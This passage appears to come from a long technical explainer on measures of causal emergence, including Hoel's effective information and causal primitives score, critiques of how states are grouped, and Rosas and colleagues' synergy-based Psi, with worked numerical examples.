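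Two measures gave odd results. One, based on flipping single bits, showed emergence in every condition tested, which Comolatti and Hoel take as a sign that it measures causation poorly. The other, Lewis's measure, averaged to zero across the system.

Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge problems with each kind of weight. They give the example of a friend who promises to water a plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. If every alternative counts equally, the Queen of England's failure to water it was just as much a cause. They think equal weights work better in a model that already contains only relevant events, such as a set of logic gates. With observed weights, a system resting in a stable state would contain no causes. They favour local weights as a compromise, but admit that this leaves open how local the weights should be.

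One defence against Aaronson is that mutual information is a poor measure of causation. In a ring of gates that each copy the one before, mutual information is zero if every gate is always in the same state, even though each gate completely controls the next. But this is an argument against using observed weights, and Aaronson asks only that the weights match across scales. An experimenter can set the gates to all their possible states equally often and derive the weights at any macroscale from those. Mutual information then fully captures the copying, and it is no higher at any macroscale than at the level of the gates.

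### The second version of the theory

The second version of the theory drops effective information and builds directly on the two ingredients that the other measures share. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, defines them for a cause *c* and an effect *e*:

sufficiency = the probability of *e* given *c*

necessity = 1 − the probability of *e* given some cause other than *c*.

A switch position is fully sufficient for light if setting it always turns the bulb on, and fully necessary if the bulb never comes on in any other position. Hoel averages sufficiency and necessity over all the transitions in a system, adds the two averages and subtracts 1. Determinism and degeneracy are the information-theoretic counterparts of sufficiency and a lack of necessity. Hoel now measures causal emergence with determinism minus degeneracy, which was called "effectiveness" in the first version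 and is now called the causal primitives score, or CP. With equal weights on *n* states, CP is effective information divided by log₂ *n*.

The second version also lets several scales contribute, whereas the first kept only the grouping with the most effective information. Hoel follows a path from the microscale up to a chosen macroscale, and each description on the path coarse-grains the one before by merging states. The change in CP at each step is that scale's causal contribution, and the total gain along the path is the system's degree of causal emergence.

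Only accurate macroscales can appear on the path. In a supplement to the 2025 preprint, Hoel describes a test that starts the system in every possible state and follows the probabilities for five time steps at both levels. He discards the macroscale if its predictions differ at all from the microscale's. The path ends at the accurate macroscale with the highest CP. If several tie, he picks the one that groups the states least, and then takes the longest path that leads there.

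In one published example, four of eight states have identical transition probabilities. CP starts at 0.66 and rises with each merger among the four. It reaches 1 when they form a single macrostate, for a total gain of 0.33 after rounding. Merging more states adds nothing, because CP can't exceed 1. For the same reason, the total gain in any system is at most 1 minus the CP of the microscale.

Hoel also measures how evenly the gains are spread over the steps, a quantity he calls emergent complexity. He divides each gain by the total and takes the entropy of the shares. A system in which one large macroscale provides most of the gain scored 1.67 bits, while a similar system with more structure at intermediate scales scored 2.56 bits. The shares can depend on which path the analyst takes through the possible groupings. *Engineering Emergence* extends the theory from a single path to the wider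 hierarchy of scales.

### The same bit divided by a smaller number

Hoel's main example of what the first version misses is a system with two blocks of four states. Each state leads to any of the four states in its own block with probability 1/4 and never leaves the block. With equal weights on all eight states, the effects are spread evenly and have an entropy of 3 bits. Each row has an entropy of 2 bits. So at the microscale

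EI = 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and CP = 1 ÷ log₂ 8 = 1/3.

When each block becomes a macrostate, each macrostate leads to itself with certainty. The effects have an entropy of 1 bit and the rows have none, so at the macroscale

EI = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and CP = 1 ÷ log₂ 2 = 1.

Effective information shows no emergence, while CP triples. The version of the score that uses sufficiency and necessity rises even more, from 1/7 to 1. Hoel finds the effective information result counterintuitive because the system obviously consists of two blocks.

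But the amount of information is the same at both levels. In each case it is the single bit that says which block the system is in. CP is higher at the macroscale because that bit is divided by 1 instead of 3. A path that merges states in the two blocks alternately makes this visible step by step, with equal weights at every scale:

| Number of states | EI | Size (log₂ of the number of states) | CP | Gain in CP |
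|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.000 bits | 3.000 bits | 0.333 | |
| 7 | 0.985 bits | 2.807 bits | 0.351 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 1.000 bits | 2.585 bits | 0.387 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.971 bits | 2.322 bits | 0.418 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 1.000 bits | 2.000 bits | 0.500 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.918 bits | 1.585 bits | 0.579 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 1.000 bits | 1.000 bits | 1.000 | 0.421 |

Effective information never rises above 1 bit. It falls slightly whenever the blocks have unequal numbers of states, because weighting the states equally then gives the larger block more total weight. The whole gain of 0.667 comes from the decrease in size.

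CP can rise from the microscale to the macroscale even when information falls. In the block system, Hoel gradually raises the probability that each of the eight states returns to itself, from 0.25 to 1. At the halfway point, 0.625, the microscale has 1.45 bits and a CP of 0.484, while the macroscale still has 1 bit and a CP of 1. The macroscale's CP is about twice as high, although it has nearly a third less information. The gain in CP shrinks to zero only when every microstate always returns to itself and the microscale's CP also reaches 1.

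### Why Hoel drops the size term

Hoel removes the size term on the grounds that size isn't comparable between scales. Each merger reduces the number of states, so effective information can fall even when the remaining causal relationships have become more certain. Measuring what each scale contributes requires a score that isolates the change in certainty. An analyst who wants a single description that balances certainty against detail can restore the size term to recover the first version.

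In the block system, the macroscale scores higher because the target of prediction changes from the next microstate to the next block, which leaves out the random part. Someone who knows the current microstate can predict the next block perfectly, but not the next microstate within it. Someone who knows only the current block can predict the next block just as well.

The score therefore depends on what an analyst records at the microscale. A perfect two-state switch, for example, has 1 bit of effective information and a CP of 1. If the description also includes a coin that is tossed at every step and affects nothing, the system has four states, effective information is still 1 bit, and CP drops to 1/2. Grouping the states to ignore the coin brings CP back to 1, so causal emergence under the theory is 1/2. Hoel could reasonably say that this is the right answer, because the coin plays no part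 in what the switch does and the coarser description leaves it out. A sceptic could equally say that the gain appears only because the analyst added the coin and then removed it.

### Observed weights and what remains of the objection

Hoel claims that gains in CP don't depend on equal weights, and supports this with the block system. If the system is equally likely to start in either block, then in the long run it spends 1/8 of its time in each microstate, and so half its time in each block. Each macrostate's weight is exactly the sum of its microstates' weights, as Aaronson requires, and even so CP rises from 1/3 to 1. Hoel still recommends equal weights at every scale, for the same reason that he doesn't want to count the atoms in a light switch, but the second version doesn't need equal weights to show a gain.

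This answers one part of Aaronson's objection. It is no longer true that demanding matched weights makes the whole effect disappear. The data-processing inequality hasn't gone away, though, and it shows what kind of gain is possible. If the weights match, a macroscale with *m* states can't carry more information than a microscale with *n* states. CP is that information divided by the size, so it rises only if

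macroscale information ÷ microscale information > log₂ *m* ÷ log₂ *n*.

The macroscale has to keep a larger share of the information than of the size. The block system keeps all the information at a third of the size. Efficient summaries do this, and it can be useful to know that a system has one. But Hoel criticises other methods because the macroscales they find may be no more than convenient compressions, and with matched weights it is hard to see how a gain in CP differs from a good compression.

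Applying CP to Aaronson's own chain shows that the weights still matter in the second version too:

| Description and weights | Information | Size | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight microstates, equal weights | 0.544 bits | 3 bits | 0.181 |
| A and B, inherited weights | 0.544 bits | 1 bit | 0.544 |
| A and B, equal weights | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

With the equal weights that Hoel recommends, CP rises by 0.819. Of this, 0.363 comes from the smaller size and remains after Aaronson's correction, while 0.456 comes from changing the weights. A reported gain in CP can therefore mix the two, and a reader can't separate them without knowing the score with matched weights.

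Aaronson's basic claim was that the complete microstate lets an observer predict at least as well as any summary of it. In the comments under his post, he limited the claim to information in Shannon's sense. It does not cover how much computation a prediction takes, so a macroscale could still be far more practical to use. Hoel accepts the claim but holds that prediction and causation are different.

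Whether causal strength should be measured in bits or as a fraction of size is still disputed. Hoel's earlier examples support a different answer from his later theory. In the primer, he counted it in favour of effective information that the 256-setting dial scores higher than the switch, but the two score the same under CP.

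## Does the result depend on how the states are grouped?

Yes, the result depends on the grouping, often heavily. The states of an eight-state system can be grouped in 4,140 ways, with scores ranging from far below the microscale's to far above it. A high score also does not guarantee that a grouping describes the system correctly. Hoel has a test that rejects incorrect groupings, but it requires an exact match that measured systems will rarely provide.

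The number of possible groupings grows quickly with the number of states. Five states can be grouped in 52 ways, six in 203 and ten in 115,975. These figures assume that the analyst groups causes and effects in the same way. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* points out that the two groupings can differ, which gives eight states about 17 million combinations.

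### Fixing a grouping or searching for one

One way to choose a grouping is to fix it in advance to match what researchers want to study, such as the "up" and "down" positions of a light switch or a particular persona variable in a chatbot. The score then applies to the grouping they care about. Even if that score is low, another grouping might have scored higher, as with the two ways of defining "on" and "off" for the four unreliable AND gates.

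The other way is to search for the grouping with the highest score, as Hoel does. With eight states, a computer can try every grouping. For larger systems, Hoel suggests merging states step by step until further merging barely raises the score, but warns that this can stop too early, at a local peak. Yuan and colleagues describe a machine-learning method, the Neural Information Squeezer, that learns a grouping from recordings of a system. It found the same grouping Hoel had used for the four AND gates, without any information about how the gates pair up.

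A search can also find a useless grouping. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a rule that assigns every microstate the same macro value, combined with the macro law "stay as you are". Effective information is calculated over the whole range of the macro variable, including values that no microstate produces, so the law looks perfectly reliable and scores very well. But the macro variable never changes, so it describes nothing. The Neural Information Squeezer therefore includes a constraint that a decoder must be able to turn the macro prediction back into a reasonably accurate prediction of the next microstate.

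Hoel thinks that every large system with enough structure may have some macroscale with a CP close to 1, especially if the analyst tolerates small inaccuracies. If so, finding a high-scoring grouping in a large neural network would not be surprising, and the interesting question would be which grouping it was.

### Macrostates with mixed effects

One of Eberhardt and Lee's two complaints about Hoel's groupings is that setting a macrostate can be ambiguous, because its microstates may have different effects.

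The standard example, from the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines, is total cholesterol. It adds together LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* explains that a medium total can mean medium amounts of both, or low HDL with high LDL. Suppose the risk of heart disease is 10% in the first case and 30% in the second. Then setting total cholesterol to medium has no single effect on the risk. Hoel's rule, which averages evenly over the microstates, gives 20%, which neither way of carrying out the intervention would produce.

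A reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee explained why this kind of averaging is worse than the everyday kind. Researchers often average over patients who respond differently to the same drug, and causal models can handle that. Here, the average is over different versions of the cause. A cause's effect shouldn't depend on how the cause was brought about, but with total cholesterol it does. Someone who knows that a diet raised total cholesterol by raising LDL can predict the diet's effects better than someone who knows only the new total.

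Whether a grouping is ambiguous depends on the effect in question. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* notes that total cholesterol could be a good variable for a disease that depended only on the total. In some cases even the direction of causation is unclear. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes a system of four variables in which X₁ influences Y₁, and Y₂ influences X₂. If an analyst averages the X's into one macro variable and the Y's into another, someone who can change only X₁ will find that the X average affects the Y average, while someone who can change only Y₂ will find the reverse.

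Eberhardt, in *Causal Macro Variables*, proposes avoiding ambiguity by merging only states that have the same causal effect. If HDL and LDL affected the heart equally, adding them together would be fine. Because the rule concerns effects under intervention, it can require fewer groups than prediction does. In a toy example with images, a horizontal bar and a vertical bar both predicted a behaviour, and the images fell into four classes. Only the horizontal bar caused the behaviour, so there were two classes when an experimenter set the image. Eberhardt and colleagues also applied the approach to wind and sea-surface temperature data from the equatorial Pacific, and it identified El Niño without anyone specifying it beforehand.

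### A reviewer's reply, and a chain that tests it

Another reviewer was less worried, expecting that if HDL and LDL have opposite effects, combining them would reduce the causal power of the total. The reviewer called Hoel's approach "a bit mercenary" because it measures only the aggregate strength of a causal relationship and ignores what the variables mean, but did not see this as a problem in itself.

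This is a reasonable reply in the cholesterol case. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the total would carry no information about heart disease, and a search for the highest score would have no reason to choose it. But mixed effects don't always cancel. Take a chain of eight states:

| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | any of 1 to 7, each with probability 1/7 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 |

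One analyst groups states 1 to 7 as A and leaves state 8 on its own as B. Another groups states 1 to 6 as C, and 7 and 8 as D. Both end up with the same table. The larger group stays where it is with probability 6/7 and moves to the smaller group with probability 1/7, while the smaller group always stays where it is. The two descriptions therefore have the same score, 0.689, but for different reasons:

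| Description | What the members of the larger group do | CP |
|---|---|---|
| Eight microstates | | 0.270 |
| A (1 to 7) and B (8) | 1 to 6 always stay in A, and 7 always leaves | 0.689 |
| C (1 to 6) and D (7 and 8) | each one stays in C with probability 6/7 | 0.689 |

Setting the system to C has the same effect whichever of C's states the experimenter uses, but setting it to A is ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol. From six of A's states the system is certain to stay in A, and from the seventh it is certain to leave.

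These two descriptions tie for the highest CP of any grouping with at least two groups. States 1 to 6 behave identically, as do 7 and 8, so no description of the chain can carry more than 1 bit. With three or more groups, the size is at least 1.585 bits, which limits CP to 0.631. All other groupings into two groups score below 0.689. So a search based on CP alone could return the ambiguous description.

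The first version of the theory does better here. Both descriptions have 0.689 bits of effective information, less than the microscale's 0.811, so neither counts as emergent. But this depends on the size of the chain. With 14 scattering states instead of six, both descriptions have 0.820 bits, more than the microscale's 0.544.

### Grouping states and skipping time steps

Eberhardt and Lee's other complaint is about time. An analyst can simplify a system by grouping its states or by looking at it only every second step. With Hoel's method, the result of doing both sometimes depends on which the analyst does first.

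Three states are enough to show this. State 1 always leads to 2, state 2 always leads to 3, and state 3 leads back to itself. As a transition matrix:

| Current state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Call states 1 and 2 "early" and state 3 "late". Suppose the analyst groups the states before skipping. Setting the system to "early" means setting it to state 1 half the time and state 2 the other half. State 1 leads to another early state and state 2 leads to a late one, so "early" stays early with probability 1/2. Applying this rule twice gives a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 that the system is still early after two steps.

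Now suppose the analyst skips steps before grouping the states. After two steps, the system is in state 3 regardless of which of the three states it started in, so the probability that it is still early is 0.

| Order | Early to early | Early to late | Late to late | EI over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group, then skip | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.138 bits |
| Skip, then group | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

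The second row is correct. After two steps the starting state has no effect, but the grouped description implies that it has 0.138 bits of influence.

The error comes from the averaging. Hoel's rule spreads the intervention evenly over states 1 and 2, which is fine for the initial setting. But if the system is still early after one step, it must be in state 2, which always leads to state 3. Applying the macro table a second time in effect spreads the system evenly over both states again. Eberhardt and Lee blame both problems they identify on the averaging steps and on an even distribution unrelated to the system under study.

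Yuan and colleagues treat this as a reason to constrain groupings. The same issue would matter for a persona description. One researcher might measure how a persona variable changes from each token to the next and use repeated multiplication to predict the change over 100 tokens, while another might measure the change over 100 tokens directly. If the results disagree, the direct measurement is the one to believe.

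The two complaints are separate, because the description of the eight-state chain in terms of A and B is ambiguous but still gives the right answer for two steps. If the experimenter starts the system in one of states 1 to 7, each with equal probability, and it stays in A after one step, it is again equally likely to be in any of the seven. The macro table therefore gives the correct chance that the system has left A after two steps, which is 1 − (6/7)² = 13/49.

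### Hoel's consistency check

Hoel's second version addresses both complaints with a five-step test that discards inaccurate macroscales. Hoel pictures random walkers, one starting in each microstate, and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the microscale and macroscale predictions at each step. A grouping passes only if the total is zero.

The C and D description passes. The A and B description fails because a walker that starts in state 7 is certain to be in B after one step, but the macro table gives this a probability of 1/7. The "early" and "late" description also fails, because a walker that starts in state 1 is certain to be early after one step, but the macro table gives this a probability of 1/2.

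Because divergences can't be negative, the total is zero only if every one of them is zero, including those for the first step. So all the microstates in a group must have the same chance of leading to any given group. This is Eberhardt's rule of merging states that have the same effect, with the next macrostate as the effect. It removes the ambiguity and keeps the macro table correct however many steps the analyst takes, so grouping states and skipping steps give the same result in either order. The result also no longer depends on how the experimenter divides an intervention among the members of a group, although it still depends on the weights on the groups.

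Starting the walkers in every state is important. Hoel's earlier work with Brennan Klein compared only the long-run frequencies at the two scales. Both faulty descriptions would pass that weaker test, because each system eventually enters its last state and stays there, and the macro tables correctly predict this.

The check doesn't choose a grouping, so the analyst still needs a score to choose among those that pass. In the eight-state chain, 407 of the 4,140 groupings pass. One is the microscale, and another puts all eight states into a single group, which passes in any system because it predicts only that the system will be in some state. Hoel stresses that passing is not a sign of emergence, since it shows only that a macroscale is a valid compression. Among the passing groupings with at least two groups, the C and D grouping has the highest CP, so the check and the score together break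 its tie with the A and B grouping.

The check is also very strict. If state 6 left C with a probability of 0.144 instead of 1/7 (about 0.143), C and D would fail. In a matrix of arbitrary probabilities, the microscale and the single group are almost always the only groupings that pass. A matrix estimated from recordings of a real system will contain small errors everywhere, so an analyst would have to accept some inconsistency, which would bring back some of the ambiguity the check was meant to remove.

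### Groupings that lose information

The same difficulty arises in causal abstraction, the study of when a coarse causal model is faithful to a finer one. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines a series of increasingly strict standards. The loosest lets a coarse model qualify because of the "right" choice of probability distribution, which can hide differences between the two models. The next standard, for deterministic models, does not allow this. The A and B description has this kind of hidden difference, because it is accurate only when the experimenter spreads interventions evenly over all seven states in A.

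*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) instead tries to provide a consistent way to reason about groupings that fail. It argues that researchers need one because, in practice, they often use summaries that mix different effects, such as total cholesterol, or can't check whether their summaries do. Its "projected abstractions" treat the lost detail as part of the unobserved background of the coarse model. In the eight-state chain, whether A happens to be state 7 would become a hidden random factor, and "A leaves with probability 1/7" would be a legitimate statement about a noisy macrostate.

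This approach seems more realistic for large systems than rejecting every imperfect grouping. But the hidden factor needs a probability, which a new kind of intervention could change. If someone found a way to set A that nearly always used state 7, the system would nearly always leave.

This is a practical concern for a persona variable. Two methods of making a model "more sarcastic" could produce the same value of the variable through quite different activations. If the model then behaved differently under the two methods, the effect of sarcasm would be as ambiguous as the effect of total cholesterol.

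### Keeping more than one grouping

In *Engineering Emergence*, Abel Jansma and Hoel calculate CP for every possible grouping, so they don't have to choose just one. They compare each grouping with all the finer ones, meaning those that split its groups further. They keep a grouping if its CP is higher than that of every finer one, and they count the margin over the best of these as its own contribution. They call the remaining groupings the emergent hierarchy.

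In one example, a system with six states has a microscale CP of 0.63. Two groupings reduce the system by the same amount but change CP in opposite directions. One lowers it to 0.13 because it combines states in a way that makes the next macrostate very hard to predict. The other groups the states into suitable pairs and raises CP to 0.84. Reducing the number of states is therefore not enough to raise CP.

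Another example has five states: a source that the system leaves, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks where it ends up. Of the 52 possible groupings, five remain. The one that contributes most has the source, the cycle and the sinks as three groups, which is probably what a person would have picked. Jansma and Hoel also arrange states in cycles that can't be simplified in stages, and so build systems in which only one of 877 groupings contributes anything.

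These results show that a simple rule can reduce a very long list of groupings to a short and sensible one. The rule also makes the answer less dependent on one analyst's preferences, since nobody has to pick a path through the groupings. But it compares each grouping only with finer versions of itself, so several conflicting groupings can remain.

Jansma and Hoel also leave out the consistency check. They report that it made no significant difference to their results, but do not show the data. It would make a difference in the eight-state chain. The description A and B has a CP of 0.689, higher than any finer description. The microscale has a CP of 0.270, and the other finer descriptions, which have three or more groups, have at most 0.631. A and B therefore stays in the hierarchy, and so does C and D, which has exactly the same CP. Without the check, the method keeps both a misleading description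 and an accurate one.

The method also needs a complete and correct transition matrix and a microscale chosen in advance. Jansma and Hoel say they assume both for simplicity. Their largest systems have 40 states, and for those they sample promising groupings instead of trying them all. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states and a matrix with over a million entries. Nobody has the matrix for a language model, and the hierarchy's starting point would depend on the choice of microscale, much as synergy depends on the choice of parts.

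### Emergence relative to a grouping

Kaiwei Liu and Jiang Zhang accept this dependence and build it into the definition of emergence. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them, to state what the various theories have in common. Under their definition, a claim of emergence must name a coarse-graining and a property that it is supposed to improve. The coarse-graining must be of a kind that the field allows and must do more than relabel the states, and the property must actually improve.

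The property could be effective information or CP, but it doesn't have to involve causes or change over time. In one example, Liu and Zhang reduce a network of 450 nodes to a network of nine communities, and the property is how tightly connected the network is. One network improves on all three measures of connectedness, while another, reduced by the same amount, gets worse on all three.

Liu and Zhang conclude that emergence depends on the observer, in the sense that different groupings keep different distinctions. Searching for the best grouping reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it, because the result is best only for the chosen property and constraints, and several groupings may tie. Some critics therefore doubt that the gain belongs to the system at all. In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) questions whether the gain is genuinely causal or emergent. Liu and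 Zhang hold that a system has no privileged description that would settle the matter, and that each scientific field has to decide which properties and groupings are worth comparing.

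## How do Rosas and colleagues define causal emergence?

Rosas and colleagues call a feature of a system causally emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no single part predicts. They compare the feature with the parts taken separately, whereas Hoel compares a coarse description with the complete microstate. The complete microstate still predicts the future at least as well as the feature, so the definition doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality.

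To apply it, an analyst has to work out which information the parts hold separately and which they hold only together.

### Dividing up information

Williams and Beer proposed a method for this in 2010, called partial information decomposition (PID). With two sources, X₁ and X₂, it divides the information they give about a target Y into four portions:

- redundant information, which either source provides by itself
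- information unique to X₁
- information unique to X₂
- synergistic information, which the sources provide only together

In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) give the example of a pair of eyes. Colour is redundant, because a person can still see it with either eye closed, while stereoscopic depth is synergistic. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) use the example of two letters. A message is synergistic if one letter contains it in encrypted form and the other explains how to decrypt it, and redundant if both letters contain it unencrypted.

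The portions have to add up to the ordinary mutual information:

I(X₁;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Exclusive-or is the standard example of pure synergy. Let X₁ and X₂ be two fair coin tosses, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only one toss leaves the odds on Y even, so I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y) are both zero. If no portion can be negative, the redundant and unique portions must be zero too. The two tosses together determine Y, so they provide 1 bit of information about it, all of it synergistic.

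In other cases, the equations don't determine the redundancy and synergy. Suppose Y is 1 only if both tosses are 1, as in an AND gate. Each toss alone gives 0.311 bits about Y, and the two together give 0.811. Subtracting the first two equations from the third shows that synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.811 − 0.622 = 0.189 bits. But there are three equations and four unknowns, so redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits.

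| Target | One source alone | Both sources | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toss, which both sources record | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Exclusive-or of two tosses | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| AND of two tosses | 0.311 bits | 0.811 bits | 0 to 0.311 bits | 0.189 to 0.5 bits |

To get a single answer for the AND gate, an analyst has to add a formula for one of the portions, usually redundancy. Researchers disagree about which formula to use.

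### The 2020 definition

Let X be the current state of all the parts, X′ their state at some later time, and V a feature that supervenes on X. Rosas and colleagues say that V shows causal emergence of order *k* if it has information about X′ that no group of *k* or fewer parts has. For order 1, V must have information that no single part has, and for order 2, information that no single part or pair has. A feature that is emergent at one order is also emergent at every lower order.

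A system therefore needs at least two parts to have an emergent feature, and the feature can't be a function of just one of them. The feature can be a noisy reading of the system, but it generally has to come from the state at a single time. A persona score averaged over the last hundred tokens would usually fail this condition, unless the analyst counted those tokens as part of the current state.

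Rosas and colleagues argue that a feature can be fixed by a system's parts and still have causal power that the parts lack, an idea philosophers have often suspected is contradictory. They answer that the parts fix the feature at one instant (a relation called supervenience), while causal power, in their sense, is prediction across time. The feature is also fixed by all the parts together, but it only has to predict more than they do separately. Rosas and colleagues distinguish their theory from the philosopher David Chalmers's strong emergence because theirs concerns what a feature predicts, not whether anyone could explain the feature in terms of its parts.

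### Parity, decoupling and downward causation

The "same or different" system from earlier is the two-unit version of an example in the 2020 paper. With three bits, the feature is parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd. All eight states are equally likely at the start. At each step, the system keeps its parity with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches it, then moves at random to one of the four states with the resulting parity.

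Knowing one or two of the three bits reveals nothing about the parity, because the remaining bits are equally likely to make the total even or odd. No single bit or pair of bits therefore predicts anything about the next state. The current parity gives 0.531 bits of information about the next parity, by the same calculation as for two units. Parity is therefore emergent of order 2, although it predicts no better than the complete microstate, which also gives 0.531 bits.

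In this system, even an observer who knew the complete current state couldn't predict any single future bit. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling. Formally, a feature shows causal decoupling when its current and future values share information that no part has at either time. They call a feature whose influence is entirely of this kind a "statistical ghost".

Rosas and colleagues call it downward causation when a feature has unique information about the future of a particular part. This happens if the rule is changed so that the current parity sets the next first bit and coin tosses set the other two. The parity then predicts the next first bit perfectly, which no single bit does. It no longer predicts the next parity, because the coin tosses make that parity random. A rule that sets the next first bit to the current parity and also keeps the parity with probability 0.9 produces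 both effects.

| Rule | Information from parity about next parity | Information from parity about next first bit | Information from any single bit about next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity tends to persist | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Parity sets the first bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both | 0.531 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The two figures in the last row can't be added, because both come from knowing the current parity, which is only 1 bit.

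The term "downward causation" overstates what the second rule does. A circuit designer would describe the rule as a gate whose output depends on all three of its inputs. Only the three bits of the previous step affect the first bit.

### When a system has an emergent feature

Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent feature of order *k* exactly when its parts have synergy about the future beyond groups of size *k*, meaning that the parts together contain information about the future that groups of that size lack. The proof treats the entire microstate as a feature. When there is synergy, the microstate itself is emergent because it contains this information. Every other feature is computed from the microstate and can't contain more of this information than the microstate does, so no feature is emergent without synergy.

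The amount of synergy is therefore an upper limit on how emergent any feature can be, and Rosas and colleagues call it the system's emergence capacity. In principle, an analyst can measure it without choosing a feature first, which is an advantage over Hoel's method, where someone has to find the right grouping. But a feature that summarises nothing, such as the complete microstate, can satisfy the theorem. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the complete microstate is usually a poor way to represent what is emergent, and that researchers will want something shorter. For a language model, the theorem could show that some emergent feature exists, but not that it is the persona.

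### Psi

Measuring synergy directly becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer a test for a feature that someone already suspects of being emergent. At order 1 it is

Psi = I(V;V′) − the sum of I(Xⱼ;V′) over all the parts,

where V′ is the feature's later value and Xⱼ is the current state of part *j*. An analyst needs to estimate the relation between only two variables at a time, and the work grows in proportion to the number of parts. When parity tends to persist, Psi is 0.531 − 0 = 0.531 bits.

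A positive Psi is sufficient for emergence. V can't predict V′ better than the complete microstate does, so Psi is at most the microstate's information about V′ minus the parts' separate contributions. That subtraction removes all the unique and redundant information at least once, so anything left over must be synergy. The proof in Rosas and colleagues' appendix shows only that the system has some emergent feature, which is slightly weaker than their stated result that V itself is emergent.

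A negative or zero Psi is inconclusive, because Psi subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it. Suppose ten parts jointly carry 0.5 bits of synergistic information about V′, and each also carries the same 0.1 bits of redundant information about it. If V captures all of this, it has 0.6 bits of information about V′. The parts' individual contributions add up to 10 × 0.1 = 1 bit, so Psi is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 bits despite the synergy.

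Psi can also miss downward causation. Under the rule where parity sets only the first bit, parity doesn't predict its own future, so Psi is zero. Rosas and colleagues have a separate test for this, which uses the future of a single part in place of V′, and here it gives 1 bit. A third quantity, Gamma, is the most information V has about any single future part. If Psi is positive and Gamma is zero, that is sufficient for causal decoupling.

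These tests are meaningful only if V supervenes on the recorded parts. For example, a clock on the laboratory wall would have a high Psi relative to a monkey's neurons, because the clock's current reading predicts its next one and no neuron's activity does.

### Particles, flocks and a monkey's wrist

Rosas and colleagues first tried Psi on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to the number of neighbours that are on. Some patterns, called particles, hold together as they move. The researchers started 15-by-15 grids with up to two particles facing each other, varied the types and positions at random, and ran each grid for 1,000 steps. V recorded which types of particle were present, but not where they were.

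The starting types had 0.99 bits of information about the final types. Psi was 0.58, so the 225 cells' separate contributions added up to about 0.41. Gamma was only 0.009, and Rosas and colleagues suggest that the particles may be causally decoupled from the cells. The result fits the common intuition about the Game of Life, but the experiment's design probably contributed to it. Because the particles started in random places, no single cell could contain much information about which types were present.

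The next test used ten simulated birds that steer towards the flock, align with their neighbours and avoid the nearest bird. V was the flock's centre of mass. Psi was positive when avoidance was moderate and the flock kept forming and breaking up. With strong avoidance, the birds scattered and the centre of mass no longer predicted its own movement well. Without avoidance, the birds circled together and the centre of mass was highly predictable, but Psi was negative because so much of the information was redundant.

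For the last test, the researchers used recordings from 64 electrodes on the left side of the brain of a macaque that was reaching for things. The position of the macaque's wrist doesn't supervene on the recordings, because the electrodes don't record much of the relevant brain activity. So the researchers trained a program to estimate the wrist's position from the recordings, and used the estimate as V. Over 8 milliseconds, Psi was 1.275 and Gamma was 0.049, and Psi stayed positive for intervals of up to about 0.2 seconds. Signals that change slowly are partly predictable from their own past, so the researchers also trained the program on wrist positions in shuffled order. Psi was then significantly lower, which suggests that the smoothness of the signals doesn't account for the whole result.

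Mediano and colleagues also review brain-scan studies that measured synergy itself and found more of it in human association areas, which combine information from several senses, than in sensory and motor areas. The studies analysed two brain regions at a time because nobody had an efficient way to estimate this kind of synergy for three or more.

### Correcting the double counting

In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) add back the redundancy that Psi subtracts too many times. Their simplest correction adds the information shared by all *n* parts back *n* − 1 times. In the example with ten parts, this adds 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 bits to the Psi value of −0.4 bits and recovers the 0.5 bits of synergy. Further corrections add back information shared by smaller groups.

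Sas and colleagues repeated the flock simulation and also analysed films of six groups of ten fish swimming in a tank:

| Group | Psi | Psi after the simplest correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flock, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated flock, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Real fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

With all the corrections applied, the flock with no avoidance scored higher than the one with moderate avoidance. Double counting therefore seems to explain much of the earlier finding that emergence peaks between order and disorder.

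The corrections require a formula for redundancy, which the original Psi does not need. Sas and colleagues use one that sets the redundancy of a group of parts equal to the information from its least informative member. With this formula, the full correction amounts to subtracting only the contribution of the most informative part. The resulting criterion is easy to meet for a centre of mass, because its position depends on all ten fish and any one fish is unlikely to predict it equally well.

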